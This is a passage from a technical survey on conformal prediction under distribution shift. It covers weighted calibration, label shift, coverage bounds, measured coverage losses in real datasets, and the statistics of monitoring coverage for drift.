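If the class of shifts is so large that the regression has at least as many free coefficients as examples, the regression can fit every score exactly, including the candidate's, and the set then contains every value. Gibbs and colleagues avoid this by penalizing complicated functions. The penalty makes coverage deviate from the target, but they can estimate by how much for each shift. Exact protection against all covariate shifts would mean exact coverage at every input, which the impossibility theorems rule out for any useful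 method.

### Weighted conformal prediction

When the shift is known, a user can correct for that shift alone. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, did this by weighting the calibration scores. Suppose someone shuffles the n calibration examples together with the new one. Under exchangeability, each of the n + 1 examples is equally likely to be the new one. If the new example comes from Q instead, the likelihood that example i is the new one is proportional to Q(xᵢ) times the product of P(xⱼ) over all the others, and hence to w(xᵢ). The weights are therefore

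pᵢ(x) = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)) for i = 1, …, n,

pₙ₊₁(x) = w(x) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)).

The threshold q(x) is the smallest value t for which the calibration scores at or below t have a total weight of at least 1 − α. If the new input's own weight pₙ₊₁(x) exceeds α, no finite value qualifies and the set contains every label. With the correct weights, marginal coverage under Q is at least 1 − α. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because any constant factor cancels.

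After the takeover, a patient from group B has weight 0.5/0.1 = 5 and one from group A has weight 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. If 450 of the 500 calibration patients come from group A and 50 from group B, each group has half the total weight. The weighting reduces precision. A common formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 180 patients instead of 500.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested density-ratio weighting on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, where the variability of the noise depends on the inputs. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90% target, ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of unshifted test cases. When the researchers resampled the test cases to favour certain inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting with the true density ratio raised it to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from split to split, as expected, because weighting reduces the effective sample size.

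Weighting restores average coverage, but not necessarily coverage within each group. In the hospital after the takeover, 97% coverage in group A and 83% in group B would satisfy the guarantee. Weighting also doesn't correct for the other two kinds of drift, in which the inputs have not changed.

#### When the weights fail

The guarantee requires every region of inputs that occurs in deployment to also have positive probability at calibration. *KMM-CP* (2026) makes the same assumption. If the hospital calibrates on adults and then admits children, the calibration data provide no evidence about the children's scores. The true ratio for a child is infinite, but estimation software will usually return a finite number, and the predictor will then produce a set that looks ordinary but has no guarantee.

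Even where the populations overlap, users normally have to estimate the ratio. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) cites a bound by Lei and Candès on the resulting loss of marginal coverage, ½ E_P|ŵ(X) − w(X)|, where w is the true ratio and ŵ is the estimate. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a similar bound for missing data, using the distance between the true target population and the one implied by the estimated weights. Suppose the hospital believes that group B makes up 30% of its new patients, but the true share is 50%. The bound then permits a loss of up to 20 percentage points. If the weighted sets cover 96% of group A and 76% of group B, they would meet the 90% target under the hospital's assumed mix, but their true overall coverage is 86%.

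Even a correct ratio can make the threshold unstable if it is very large for some inputs. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) describes a population whose only change is that a small share of cases now comes from one tiny region. If that share is 5% and the region holds 0.1% of the calibration population, inputs there have weight 51 and all others have weight 0.95. A calibration set of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no example from the region. If it contains one, that example has almost a tenth of the total weight and can move the threshold a long way. The guarantee still holds on average over calibration sets, but a hospital has only one calibration set.

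Their remedy is to cap the weights at some value B while estimating them and raise the coverage target to compensate for the lost weight, E_P[max(w(X) − B, 0)]. In this example, a cap of 10 loses about 0.04 of the weight, so the target would rise from 90% to about 94%. A lower cap makes the threshold more stable but the sets larger.

Pournaderi shows that a large ratio matters less for marginal coverage if it affects few people. In his example, a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the population to about 1%, so its ratio is 21. Bounds that depend on the maximum ratio effectively divide the size of the calibration set by 21. His bound instead uses the average ratio among the 5% of deployment cases where it is highest, which is only 5.2. The 5% matches the permitted miss rate. This improves the bound on overall coverage, but the subgroup is still too small for the marginal guarantee to protect.

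### Why separate thresholds for each class survive label shift

Coverage for a class depends only on the scores of its members and on the threshold that applies to them. Label shift changes neither, so after the shift

overall coverage = Σ Q(y) × (coverage for class y),

with new class shares and the old class rates. If the user calibrates each class separately, every rate is at least 1 − α, and so is any average of them. The method needs only exchangeability within each class, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes, and it needs no estimate of the new class shares.

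Based on the results of Vovk's spam experiment, if spam grew to 80% of all messages without changing in character, overall miscoverage with a single threshold would rise to 8.0%, against a target of 5%. With a separate threshold for each class, it would be 5.1%. *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) reports a test with images of animals. The calibration set was 10% birds, 30% cats and 60% dogs, while each test batch had two birds, three cats and no dogs. Methods that pooled the classes could miss the target by a wide margin, while those that calibrated each class separately met it.

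The alternative, used in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021), is to weight the scores by w(y) = Q(y)/P(y). The new patient's label is unknown, so the method computes a threshold for each candidate label, using that label's weight. The class shares in deployment can be estimated from unlabelled data and the classifier's known pattern of errors. On a wine-quality dataset where the class shares changed from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%, the true weights brought coverage close to the target and estimated weights left it slightly lower. Weighting pools all the classes, which helps when some are too rare for a threshold of their own, but it restores only marginal coverage under the new shares.

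Separate thresholds do not protect coverage at a given input, because label shift changes P(y | x). The earlier record had a 95% chance of pneumonia, a 5% chance of asthma, and the prediction set {pneumonia}. If asthma becomes ten times as common relative to pneumonia, the odds of asthma to pneumonia for this record change from 5:95 to 50:95, and coverage falls from 95% to about 66%. Coverage for each class can still be at least 90%, since most asthma patients may have other records.

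The protection also ends when the cases within a class change. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* shows that no rule using only unlabelled deployment data can recover the right threshold for every class if inputs and labels may shift together without restriction.

### Bounds on the loss of overall coverage

A user who can't name the kind of drift can still ask how much damage a drift of a given size could do. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, answered this with the total variation distance, d_TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Let S be the sequence of n calibration scores followed by the new score, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the same sequence with the new score and the i-th calibration score swapped. Then

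marginal coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n + 1)) Σ d_TV(S, S⁽ⁱ⁾).

If the data are exchangeable, swapping the i-th point with the new one doesn't change the joint distribution of the scores, so every distance is zero and the usual guarantee holds. If the scores are independent, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of the i-th score and the new score. Because the bound uses scores, drift in features that the model ignores doesn't increase it.

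A matching upper bound holds for continuous scores, with an extra term of about 1/(n + 1). Coverage falls if drift makes outcomes more variable and rises if it makes them less variable.

Total variation considers every possible event, but coverage depends only on events of the form "the score is at most t". Let F_P and F_Q be the cumulative distribution functions of the score before and after the drift. With a threshold q, coverage is F_P(q) before and F_Q(q) after, so whatever the threshold turns out to be, the loss is at most

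max over t of |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)|.

This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is never larger than the total variation distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) proves the bound, without the factor of two, for independent, continuous scores when all the calibration scores share one distribution. It also gives related bounds for more general cases.

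A Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound can be much tighter than the older total variation bound. In one example, the m calibration scores are fixed and evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and the new score is uniform on that interval. Each calibration score has total variation distance 1 from the new one, so the older bound on the coverage loss approaches 200 percentage points as m grows, which is useless. For a slightly modified interval, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound limits the loss to 3/(2m).

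Neither bound limits the loss within a group, because both are computed from the scores of the whole population. In the hospital, the overall distribution function is 0.9 F_A + 0.1 F_B. Suppose that F_A rises by h(t) at each score t while F_B falls by 9h(t). The two changes cancel at every t, so the overall distribution stays the same and both bounds are zero. If h is 2 points at the threshold, this is the third drift in the table, and group B loses 18 points of coverage.

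The bounds can be misleading even without cancellation. If only one group changes and it makes up a share δ of the population, a distance of ε between the overall score distributions corresponds to a distance of ε/δ within that group. In the second drift, group B loses 30 points of coverage even though the overall distance is only 0.03.

A distance between the distributions of complete examples, inputs and labels together, would give a somewhat better bound, because the input includes group membership. If that distance is ε, coverage in a group with share δ can change by at most ε/δ. For a group that makes up a tenth of patients, a distance of 0.1 is enough to allow a complete loss of coverage. The distance is also hard to measure. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) call measuring it impractical without the densities of both distributions.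 A useful bound for group B requires comparing that group's own scores before and after the change, which takes labelled patients from group B in both periods.

### Losing coverage that had no guarantee

When the hospital took over the clinic, drift broke the marginal guarantee but did not harm conditional coverage, which stayed at 93% in group A and 63% in group B. The gap between the groups already existed, and drift only made it matter more. In this case, one could rightly object that drift cannot take away conditional coverage at every input, because it was never guaranteed.

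The objection fails for the other two drifts because coverage is different from a guarantee of coverage. Coverage in group B depends on the predictor and the population, whether or not anyone has proved a bound on it. When it falls from 63% to 33%, the patients in that group are worse off, even though no theorem guaranteed them 90% coverage.

Drift can also break conditional guarantees that held before it. If the hospital had calibrated group B separately, it would have had a proven 90% coverage guarantee for that group, but a change in the group's scores would have voided it. Even the marginal guarantee implies a minimum coverage for a group as large as A. Drift can also make methods that only approximate coverage at each input less accurate. In the theory of Min and colleagues, the ideal threshold at an input is the 1 − α quantile of the scores for that input, which these methods try to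 estimate from calibration data. Concept shift changes the quantile but not the estimate, so collecting more of the old data would only estimate the wrong threshold more precisely.

A hospital that tests whether coverage in group B is 90% will eventually reject that hypothesis even without drift, because coverage was 63% at the start. To detect a loss of coverage, the hospital needs a baseline for each group, measured on labelled patients it did not use to set the threshold. With 50 such patients from group B, the standard error of the baseline is about 7 percentage points, and with 200 it is still more than 3. A later reading of 55% from a sample of similar size would be weak evidence that coverage had changed.

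## Coverage losses measured under real shifts

How much coverage a predictor loses depends on where the change comes from. Some researchers follow one source of data through time, which is closest to deployment. Others move a predictor to a new site, or calibrate it on one style of image and test it on another. These transfers are more abrupt than most drift, and researchers often choose them because they are hard, so the results are better evidence of how coverage fails than of how often it fails.

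### Drift over time

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied sales orders during the COVID-19 pandemic. Eight gradient-boosted classifiers each predicted one field of an order, such as its payment terms. Lee trained them on orders from before February 2020, calibrated them for 90% coverage on half of the orders from February to July 2020, and measured overall coverage on the other half and on orders after July.

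The table gives averages over 50 training runs with different random seeds. The last column comes from a comparison that ended before the pandemic, with calibration in the first half of 2019 and testing in the second half.

| Predicted field | Classes | Top feature's share of importance | Coverage, Feb–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Fall in the 2019 comparison (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
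| Payment terms | 137 | 54% | 90.8% | 13.7% | 0.0 |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 51% | 93.5% | 21.8% | 0.5 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 49% | 91.2% | 72.7% | 1.5 |
| Sales group | 459 | 47% | 83.6% | 12.4% | 2.0 |
| Sales office | 25 | 43% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |
| Delivery terms (item) | 13 | 29% | 95.0% | 83.7% | 0.6 |
| Plant | 35 | 24% | 92.0% | 81.4% | 1.8 |
| Delivery terms (order) | 13 | 24% | 95.5% | 87.0% | 1.2 |

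Coverage fell by more than 70 percentage points for three fields but barely changed for the sales office, although all eight predictors were tested on the same period. The calibration orders already came from the pandemic, so its onset alone cannot explain the losses. The losses reflect changes between the first half of 2020 and the months after July.

The sales group predictor missed its coverage target even before July. Drift within those months is a more likely cause than the predictor's 459 classes, which Lee blames, because calibration used the earlier half of the period and evaluation the later half. The marginal guarantee holds for any number of classes, and with 35,737 calibration orders, chance is not a plausible explanation either.

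The averages also hide large differences between training runs. For the shipping point, mean coverage after July was 72.7% but the median was 89.9%, because most models stayed close to the target and a minority fell far below it. For the sales group, the median was 0.5%.

Lee then checked whether three standard drift indicators could separate the harmless cases from the severe ones. These were maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two samples; a classifier two-sample test, which trains a model to tell old data from new; and the population stability index, a common monitoring measure in credit scoring. All three flagged all eight tasks, but their rank correlation with the fall in coverage was at most 0.19, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With tens of thousands of orders, even a trivial change is detectable. Lee counted any stability index above 0.002 as a shift,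 whereas the conventional threshold is 0.1.

The top feature's share of total importance tracked the damage much better, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Lee computed it from SHAP values, which divide each prediction into contributions from individual features. A model that depends mostly on one feature is fragile if that feature changes. For the shipping condition and the sales group, the main feature was the order's document number, and only about 2% of its values appeared in both the training and test data. For the sales office, the main feature was the sales organisation, which had an overlap of 61%, and coverage held. New document numbers can't fully explain the losses, though, because they presumably appear every year and coverage held in 2019.

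Eight sales tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.30 to 1.00. The number of classes alone has a correlation of 0.74, and neither factor is statistically significant after controlling for the other. The correlation was also much weaker for random forests (0.30) and neural networks (0.43) on the same tasks. Adding eight datasets from other fields gives a correlation of 0.85, which the number of classes no longer explains. However, four of the added datasets contain no real shift, so coverage should have held in them regardless of concentration. Only two of the added datasets lost more than 15 points. A 40% cut-off flagged one, a forest-cover dataset that lost 82 points between wilderness areas, but missed the other.

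In *Studying and mitigating the effects of data drifts on ML model performance* (2022), Morger, Garcia de Lomana and colleagues split twelve toxicity-related datasets by publication year and used random forests to predict whether a compound was active. They aimed for 80% coverage and calibrated active and inactive compounds separately. In most cases coverage dropped drastically on newer compounds or on a company's internal data. Separate thresholds didn't prevent this, which implies that the scores within the classes had changed. Replacing the calibration set with more recent compounds, without retraining the model, often restored coverage completely, but more of the prediction sets then contained both classes. Some samples were small. The final test on the company's liver toxicity data had 50 compounds, 15 of them toxic.

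### Transfers between sites

The largest loss in medicine comes from a small study of chronic kidney disease. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained and calibrated five classifiers on records from a hospital in Vellore, India, and applied them to 97 patients in Boston. With a 90% target, overall coverage ranged from 80.3% to 98.4% on 61 test patients from Vellore, but only from 20.6% to 24.7% in Boston.

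Chance can't produce a drop of that size, but much more than the location had changed. Seven of the 24 inputs were unavailable in Boston, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data. The share of patients with the disease was 23.7% instead of 62.5%. Even the label was different, because the Indian records contain a diagnosis, while Eniolade defined the disease in Boston by a cut-off on estimated kidney function. The models ranked the Boston patients about as well as a coin toss would. Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test, not a validation. (The 80.3% in Vellore, from logistic regression, is weaker evidence of a fault. With 60 calibration patients and 61 test patients, one of five models could fall that low by chance.)

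The study doesn't report coverage by class, but its Boston figures suggest that logistic regression may have labelled every patient as ill. It returned exactly one label per patient and covered 23.7% of them, the same share that had the disease. Labelling everyone as ill would give this result, covering every ill patient and no healthy ones. Another model, XGBoost, returned an empty set for 53% of patients. An empty set counts as a miss, but unlike a wrong diagnosis, it alerts the doctor to a problem.

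Coverage can also fall only slightly when a predictor is applied to new data. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* (2024) tested a predictor of death from sepsis with a miscoverage target of 10%. It missed the outcome for 10.5% of 4,187 patients from its home hospital system and for 11.8% of more than 10,000 patients in a database covering many hospitals. The share of sets containing both outcomes rose from 29% to 39%, so the predictor kept most of its coverage by being less specific. These overall rates don't show whether the misses were concentrated among the patients who died.

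Ahmed, Rahaman and colleagues (2026), in *The dashboard says “perfect”*, measured class coverage for detectors of network attacks. They used traffic recorded in 2017 and 2018, with one class for normal traffic and six for types of attack. Class coverage fell as low as 1.6%, against a target of 90%. The change is closer to a transfer between sites than to the natural drift over time that Ahmed and colleagues describe, because the recordings come from two separate test networks and half of the trials trained detectors on the later year and tested them on the earlier one.

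### Class coverage in benchmark shifts

Studies of images and human movement have enough labelled examples to measure coverage class by class. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* compares six shifts with a 90% coverage target. Three involve classifiers that recognise actions from a person's skeletal movements. The other three use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, as a "zero-shot" classifier, which means the user names the classes in words and doesn't need to supply labelled training images.

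| Shift | Classes | Overall coverage, one threshold | Lowest class coverage, one threshold | Lowest class coverage, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, new people | 60 | 88.1% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| Actions, new camera angle | 60 | 92.4% | 80.3% | 87.5% |
| Actions, different dataset and sensor | 5 | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Photos with added noise (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 83.8% | 38.7% | 66.9% |
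| Clip art to photos (Office-Home) | 65 | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% |
| Sketches to photos (DomainNet) | 345 | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% |

Overall coverage is most misleading for the shifts from clip art and sketches to photos. It was so high that the sets looked too cautious, yet for one Office-Home class they missed the true label four times out of five. The figures average each class's coverage over ten random splits before taking the minimum, which removes some of the downward bias from picking the lowest of several noisy estimates.

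Thresholds calibrated separately for each class on the old data usually helped, but they made no difference when the sensor changed. On DomainNet, they raised the lowest class coverage but lowered average coverage for the weakest tenth of classes from 86.9% to 78.0%, and they increased the average set size from 4.9 labels to 13.9. The comparison gives class coverage only after each shift, so it does not distinguish new losses from existing gaps.

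Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, do report figures from before the shift. They tested CLIP and two similar models, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, again with a 90% target. Their main score adds up the probabilities of all labels that the model considers at least as likely as the candidate label. They calibrated on 25,000 photos from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and tested on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings per class. Coverage was 86% overall for all three models and zero for the worst class.

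The lowest of 1,000 measurements will look bad even for a good predictor. Sharma and Dutta therefore simulated a predictor with exactly 90% coverage in every class, and found that with 50 images per class, almost no classes would measure below 70%. In the real data, 10% to 12% of classes measured below 70%. Another result, that 41% to 44% of classes measured below the 90% target, is much weaker evidence, because with 50 images a class whose true coverage is exactly 90% has a 38% chance of measuring below 90%.

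Part of the coverage loss existed before the shift. On ordinary ImageNet photos, the worst class had coverage of only about 20%. On a collection of car photos, also without shift, CLIP reached 90% coverage overall but 18% for the worst class. The sketches increased the average shortfall per class and changed which classes fell short. A class's coverage on photos barely predicted its coverage on sketches, with a rank correlation below 0.2. Coverage on sketches instead followed the model's accuracy on sketches of that class, which nobody can measure without labelled sketches.

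This explains why separate thresholds computed from the photos failed. They raised the worst class's coverage to between 52% and 55% on photos but left it at zero on sketches. With a stricter target of 99.9%, coverage for CLIP's worst class still reached only 31%, and the average set contained 453 of the 1,000 labels. Larger models were more accurate, but 10% to 13% of classes still had measured coverage below 70%.

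### How often overall coverage hides a failing class

Overall coverage met the target in three of the six shifts above, but in each of those at least one class fell short, twice by more than 40 points. In the other three, overall coverage was too low, so monitoring it with enough labels could have revealed a problem, but not how bad it was for the worst class. The 4-point shortfall on ImageNet-Sketch is also unmistakable with about 50,000 labelled images. ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, better illustrates how overall coverage can hide shortfalls in individual classes. Sharma and Dutta measured overall coverage of 90.1% for CLIP and 90.5% for SigLIP on this dataset, while 1% to 7% of classes, depending on the model, had lower coverage than chance could explain.

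These counts don't give a rate for real deployments, because researchers picked the datasets and the result depends heavily on the number of classes. With more classes, each one has less effect on overall coverage, and the chance that at least one is far below the average rises.

The evidence is thinner still for natural drift. None of these studies measured coverage for groups of people, such as age bands, before and after a change in a working deployment. The COVID-19 study comes closest, but it reports only overall coverage. Overall coverage is sometimes enough to rule out a serious hidden failure. The sales office predictor missed 0.1% of orders, so any class with at least 1% of the orders must have had coverage of 90% or more. The predictor of an order's delivery terms missed 13%, so a class with as many as 13% of the orders could have had no coverage at all.

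## What counts as noise and what counts as a false alarm

Measured coverage varies even without drift, so an operator who sees low coverage one week needs to know how low it can fall by chance. This chance variation comes from the calibration examples used to set the threshold and from the limited number of labels available to check coverage afterwards.

### The luck of the calibration set

Once the hospital sets its threshold, the predictor has a single coverage rate for future patients, which is rarely exactly 90%. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes, the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this rate over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. If the calibration patients happen to be easy cases, the threshold is too low, and coverage stays below 90% for as long as the hospital uses that threshold, because the rate "is fixed once calibration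 is completed" (*Conformal Tradeoffs*, 2026).

For independent data with continuous scores, the rate follows an exact law. Given the calibration set, coverage is again F(q), where F is the score's cumulative distribution function and the threshold q is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores. Applying F to the calibration scores turns them into n independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1, so F(q) behaves like the k-th smallest of n such numbers. That variable has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, whatever the model or the data. (With tied scores, coverage tends to be at least this high, as Angelopoulos and colleagues prove.)

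In the nine-patient example from the first section, the threshold is the largest of the nine scores, so coverage is below 80% only if all nine uniform numbers are below 0.8. The chance of that is 0.8⁹, or 13%.

The mean of the Beta distribution is k/(n + 1), the marginal coverage, and its variance is about α(1 − α)/(n + 2). With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the distribution is Beta(901, 100), with a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets give coverage between 88.1% and 91.8%. Pournaderi points out that coverage is below the target about half the time for large calibration sets.

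*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) calculates how many calibration examples are needed to keep coverage close to a 90% target with 95% probability. Staying within 5 percentage points takes 128 examples, within 1 point 3,448, and within half a point 13,821.

A user can also guard against an unlucky draw by choosing a higher rank. With 1,000 examples, using the 917th smallest score instead of the 901st raises the target to 91.6% and reduces the chance of coverage below 90% to about 4%. A simpler bound, which Pournaderi traces to Vovk, limits the chance of a shortfall greater than γ to e^(−2nγ²), but it would require a target of 93.9% to give 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%.

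Weighting for covariate shift widened this spread in the test on aircraft wing noise. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) reports heavier tails on four other datasets. In the hospital after the takeover, the effective sample size was 180, so the standard deviation was probably about 2.2 points, compared with 1.3 for 500 unweighted examples.

### The noise in a monitoring window

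Suppose the hospital confirms 200 diagnoses a week and counts how many prediction sets contained the correct diagnosis. If true coverage is c, the standard error of the weekly coverage estimate is √(c(1 − c)/200), which is 2.1 percentage points when c is 90%. About 20 of the 200 patients belong to group B, where coverage is 63%, so the standard error for that group is about 11 points.

Before calibration, the number of prediction sets in a future window that will contain the true outcome follows a Beta-binomial distribution, because the random calibration sample sets the coverage rate and the window is then a random sample at that rate. Angelopoulos and Bates note that measured coverage therefore varies more than the Beta distribution alone would suggest.

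| Calibration examples | Standard deviation of true coverage (points) | Standard deviation of coverage measured on 200 labels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

With the hospital's 500 calibration patients, weekly coverage between about 85% and 95% is unremarkable. A fall from 92% one week to 87% the next is also unremarkable, because the difference between two such weeks has a standard deviation of 3 points. For group B, anything from about 40% to 85% could be chance.

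The takeover described earlier cut overall coverage to 78%, a drop that would stand out in the first week. The new strain cut it from 90% to 87%, which would be too small a change to notice that soon. In group B, however, the same strain cut coverage from 63% to 33%. With 20 labels, that drop is almost three standard errors, so even a sample that small would often reveal it.

More labels reduce the window noise but not the calibration error. If an unlucky calibration set gives true coverage of 89%, the gap from the target reaches two standard errors after about 3,900 labels, or 20 weeks. Overall coverage therefore needs a measured baseline, as coverage in group B did.

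### The cost of looking repeatedly

A result that is unusual in one week is likely to occur at least once in a year. Suppose the hospital tests every week's new labels for a fall in coverage, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. The chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the 52 tests. Weekly coverage then has to fall to 82.5%, rather than 86%, to trigger an alarm, so the monitor misses more real drops in coverage. The correction also accounts for only one year of tests. To monitor indefinitely, the hospital would have to divide the 5% among infinitely many tests, for instance by giving test i a share proportional to 1/i² or 1/2ⁱ.

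In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) tried both divisions on simulated yes-or-no data, using all the data so far at each test. With shares of 1/2ⁱ, the margin of error didn't shrink as data accumulated, because the cut-off rises as fast as the standard error falls. Shares proportional to 1/i² did better, but the margin was still wider than with a method designed for continuous monitoring.

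False alarms still accumulate when each test reuses old data, though more slowly, because successive tests resemble each other. A running average will eventually move more than any fixed number of standard errors from its true mean. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, an ordinary confidence bound with a nominal error rate of 10% stayed within that rate when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they checked it continually, the error rate quickly exceeded 10%.

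### Three measures of a monitor

Let τ be the time of the first alarm, with τ = ∞ if the alarm never comes. Researchers judge a monitor by three quantities:

- The probability of false alarm is P(τ < ∞) when nothing changes, which is the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm.
- The average run length is the expected value of τ when nothing changes.
- The detection delay is τ − T, where T is the last observation before a change and the alarm comes after it. A stricter version takes the worst case over all change times and all histories before the change.

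If the probability that a monitor ever raises a false alarm is below one, its average run length is infinite. For example, if the probability is 5%, τ is infinite in 95% of cases without drift, so its average is infinite too. A monitor with a finite average run length is therefore certain to raise a false alarm eventually. The weekly 5% test has an average run length of 20 weeks and a false-alarm probability of one.

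*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) bases the choice between the two criteria on the consequences of a false alarm. Limiting the probability of a false alarm makes sense when an alarm leads to drastic action, such as withdrawing a diagnostic tool from use. Average run length is more natural when staff can investigate an occasional false alarm and restart the monitor. A probability guarantee covers only one run, so restarting weakens it. Oda notes in *What Changed?* (2026) that a lifetime guarantee requires dividing the permitted error among the restarts.

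A long average run length does not rule out early false alarms. A monitor could raise a false alarm immediately half the time and still have a high average if it ran long enough the other half. The methods of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore also guarantee that, if the average run length is at least γ, the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/γ. For the hospital, an average run length of ten years is 104,000 labels, so the chance of a false alarm in the first year would be at most 10%.

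### Why small drifts take so long to detect

Suppose we know both the old distribution P and the new one Q. Each observation z is Q(z)/P(z) times as likely under Q as under P. The product of these ratios over the observations since a suspected change measures the evidence that the change happened. Without a change, the chance that the product ever reaches b is at most 1/b, by Ville's inequality, which the next section explains.

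After a change, the logarithm of the product grows with each observation by an average of

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q(Z)/P(Z))].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. It is zero if the two are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The product therefore takes about log b / KL(Q‖P) observations to reach b.

The required level b depends on the criterion. For an average run length of γ, the monitor can start a new product at every observation and raise an alarm when any product reaches γ, which gives a delay of about log γ / KL. To keep the probability of a false alarm below α, the monitor must divide α among all possible starting times. A start at time T gets roughly α/T, so the delay is about (log(1/α) + log T) / KL, and later changes take slightly longer to detect.

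Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that a method can achieve the leading terms, log γ / KL and log T / KL, without knowing either distribution, if the change comes late enough. They also prove that no valid method can do better to first order.

The table shows the run-length rule applied to the hospital's record of hits and misses, assuming 90% coverage before the change, an average run length of ten years and 200 new labels each week.

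| Coverage after the change | Divergence per label | Labels until the alarm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 0.062 | 190 | 1 week |
| 87% | 0.0046 | 2,500 | 3 months |
| 89% | 0.00054 | 21,400 | 2 years |

For small drops, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the drop, so halving the drop makes the delay about four times as long. Requiring more confidence adds much less delay. Extending the average run length from ten years to a hundred makes the delay only 20% longer.

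These delays are rough because γ is a cautious alarm level. A monitor tuned to one known size of drop could use a lower level with the same average run length, and would detect the two smaller drops about two to four times faster. A one-point loss would still take months to distinguish from noise. The new strain, which accounts for the 87% row, would be easier to find by monitoring group B separately, which would take about 60 labels from that group.

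A change can also come too early to detect reliably. If it comes after only 50 patients and the monitor has no other record of the old distribution, the data look like those from a hospital that always had the new distribution, except for the first 50 cases. Waiting adds data about the new distribution but none about the old. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, for any fixed change time, a monitor with false-alarm probability α for every possible distribution has barely more than an α chance of detecting some changes.

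### Window tests and classical drift detectors

Many monitoring tools compare a recent window of data with a reference window, using a two-sample test such as the ones that flagged all eight sales tasks. Such a test limits the chance of a false alarm in a single comparison between windows chosen in advance, but not over a year of repeated comparisons. The tools may also never detect a small drift if they discard the evidence from the previous window each time they test a new one.

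The result also depends on the choice of windows. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, describe a quantity whose mean rises steadily from 0 to 10. Splitting the record in the middle gives two halves whose means differ by only about 5. Splitting it near one end gives a short window that describes that end well and a long window that describes the other end poorly. Shorter windows react faster but are noisier.

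With enough labelled patients, we can tell whether coverage has fallen, even if we can't tell exactly when the distribution changed. Gower-Winter and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic, at least for coverage, when they conclude that drift detection is ill-posed partly because we can rarely check in practice whether a detected drift was real.

The classical detectors avoid fixed windows by following a model's errors one at a time. For a prediction set, an error is a miss.

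| Detector | What it tracks | When it raises an alarm | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page–Hinkley, based on Page's work of 1954 | A running sum of each error minus the average so far and a small allowance | The sum rises more than a chosen amount above its lowest point | No fixed error rate: the run length depends on the data and the chosen amount |
| DDM (drift detection method, 2004) | The error rate p so far and its standard error s | p + s exceeds its value at the lowest point by about two standard errors (p_min + 3s_min) | A nominal limit for a single look |
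| ADWIN (adaptive windowing, 2007) | A window that grows while the data look stable | Some split of the window into older and newer parts shows too large a difference in means | The chance of a false alarm at each step |

None of these limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. A common setting for ADWIN allows a 0.2% chance of one at each step. That limit alone would permit an average of one false alarm every 500 observations, though ADWIN usually raises fewer.

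Recent evaluations differ on which detector raises the fewest false alarms. Oda ran the detectors at their default settings on 40 simulated streams, ten of which contained no drift. DDM raised false alarms in 65% of the runs, ADWIN in 18% and Page–Hinkley in 13%. No DDM setting that Oda tried eliminated false alarms on the streams without drift. Page–Hinkley avoided them only when its threshold was so high that it missed every drift of one type. The test was small and was designed to show the advantages of Oda's own method.

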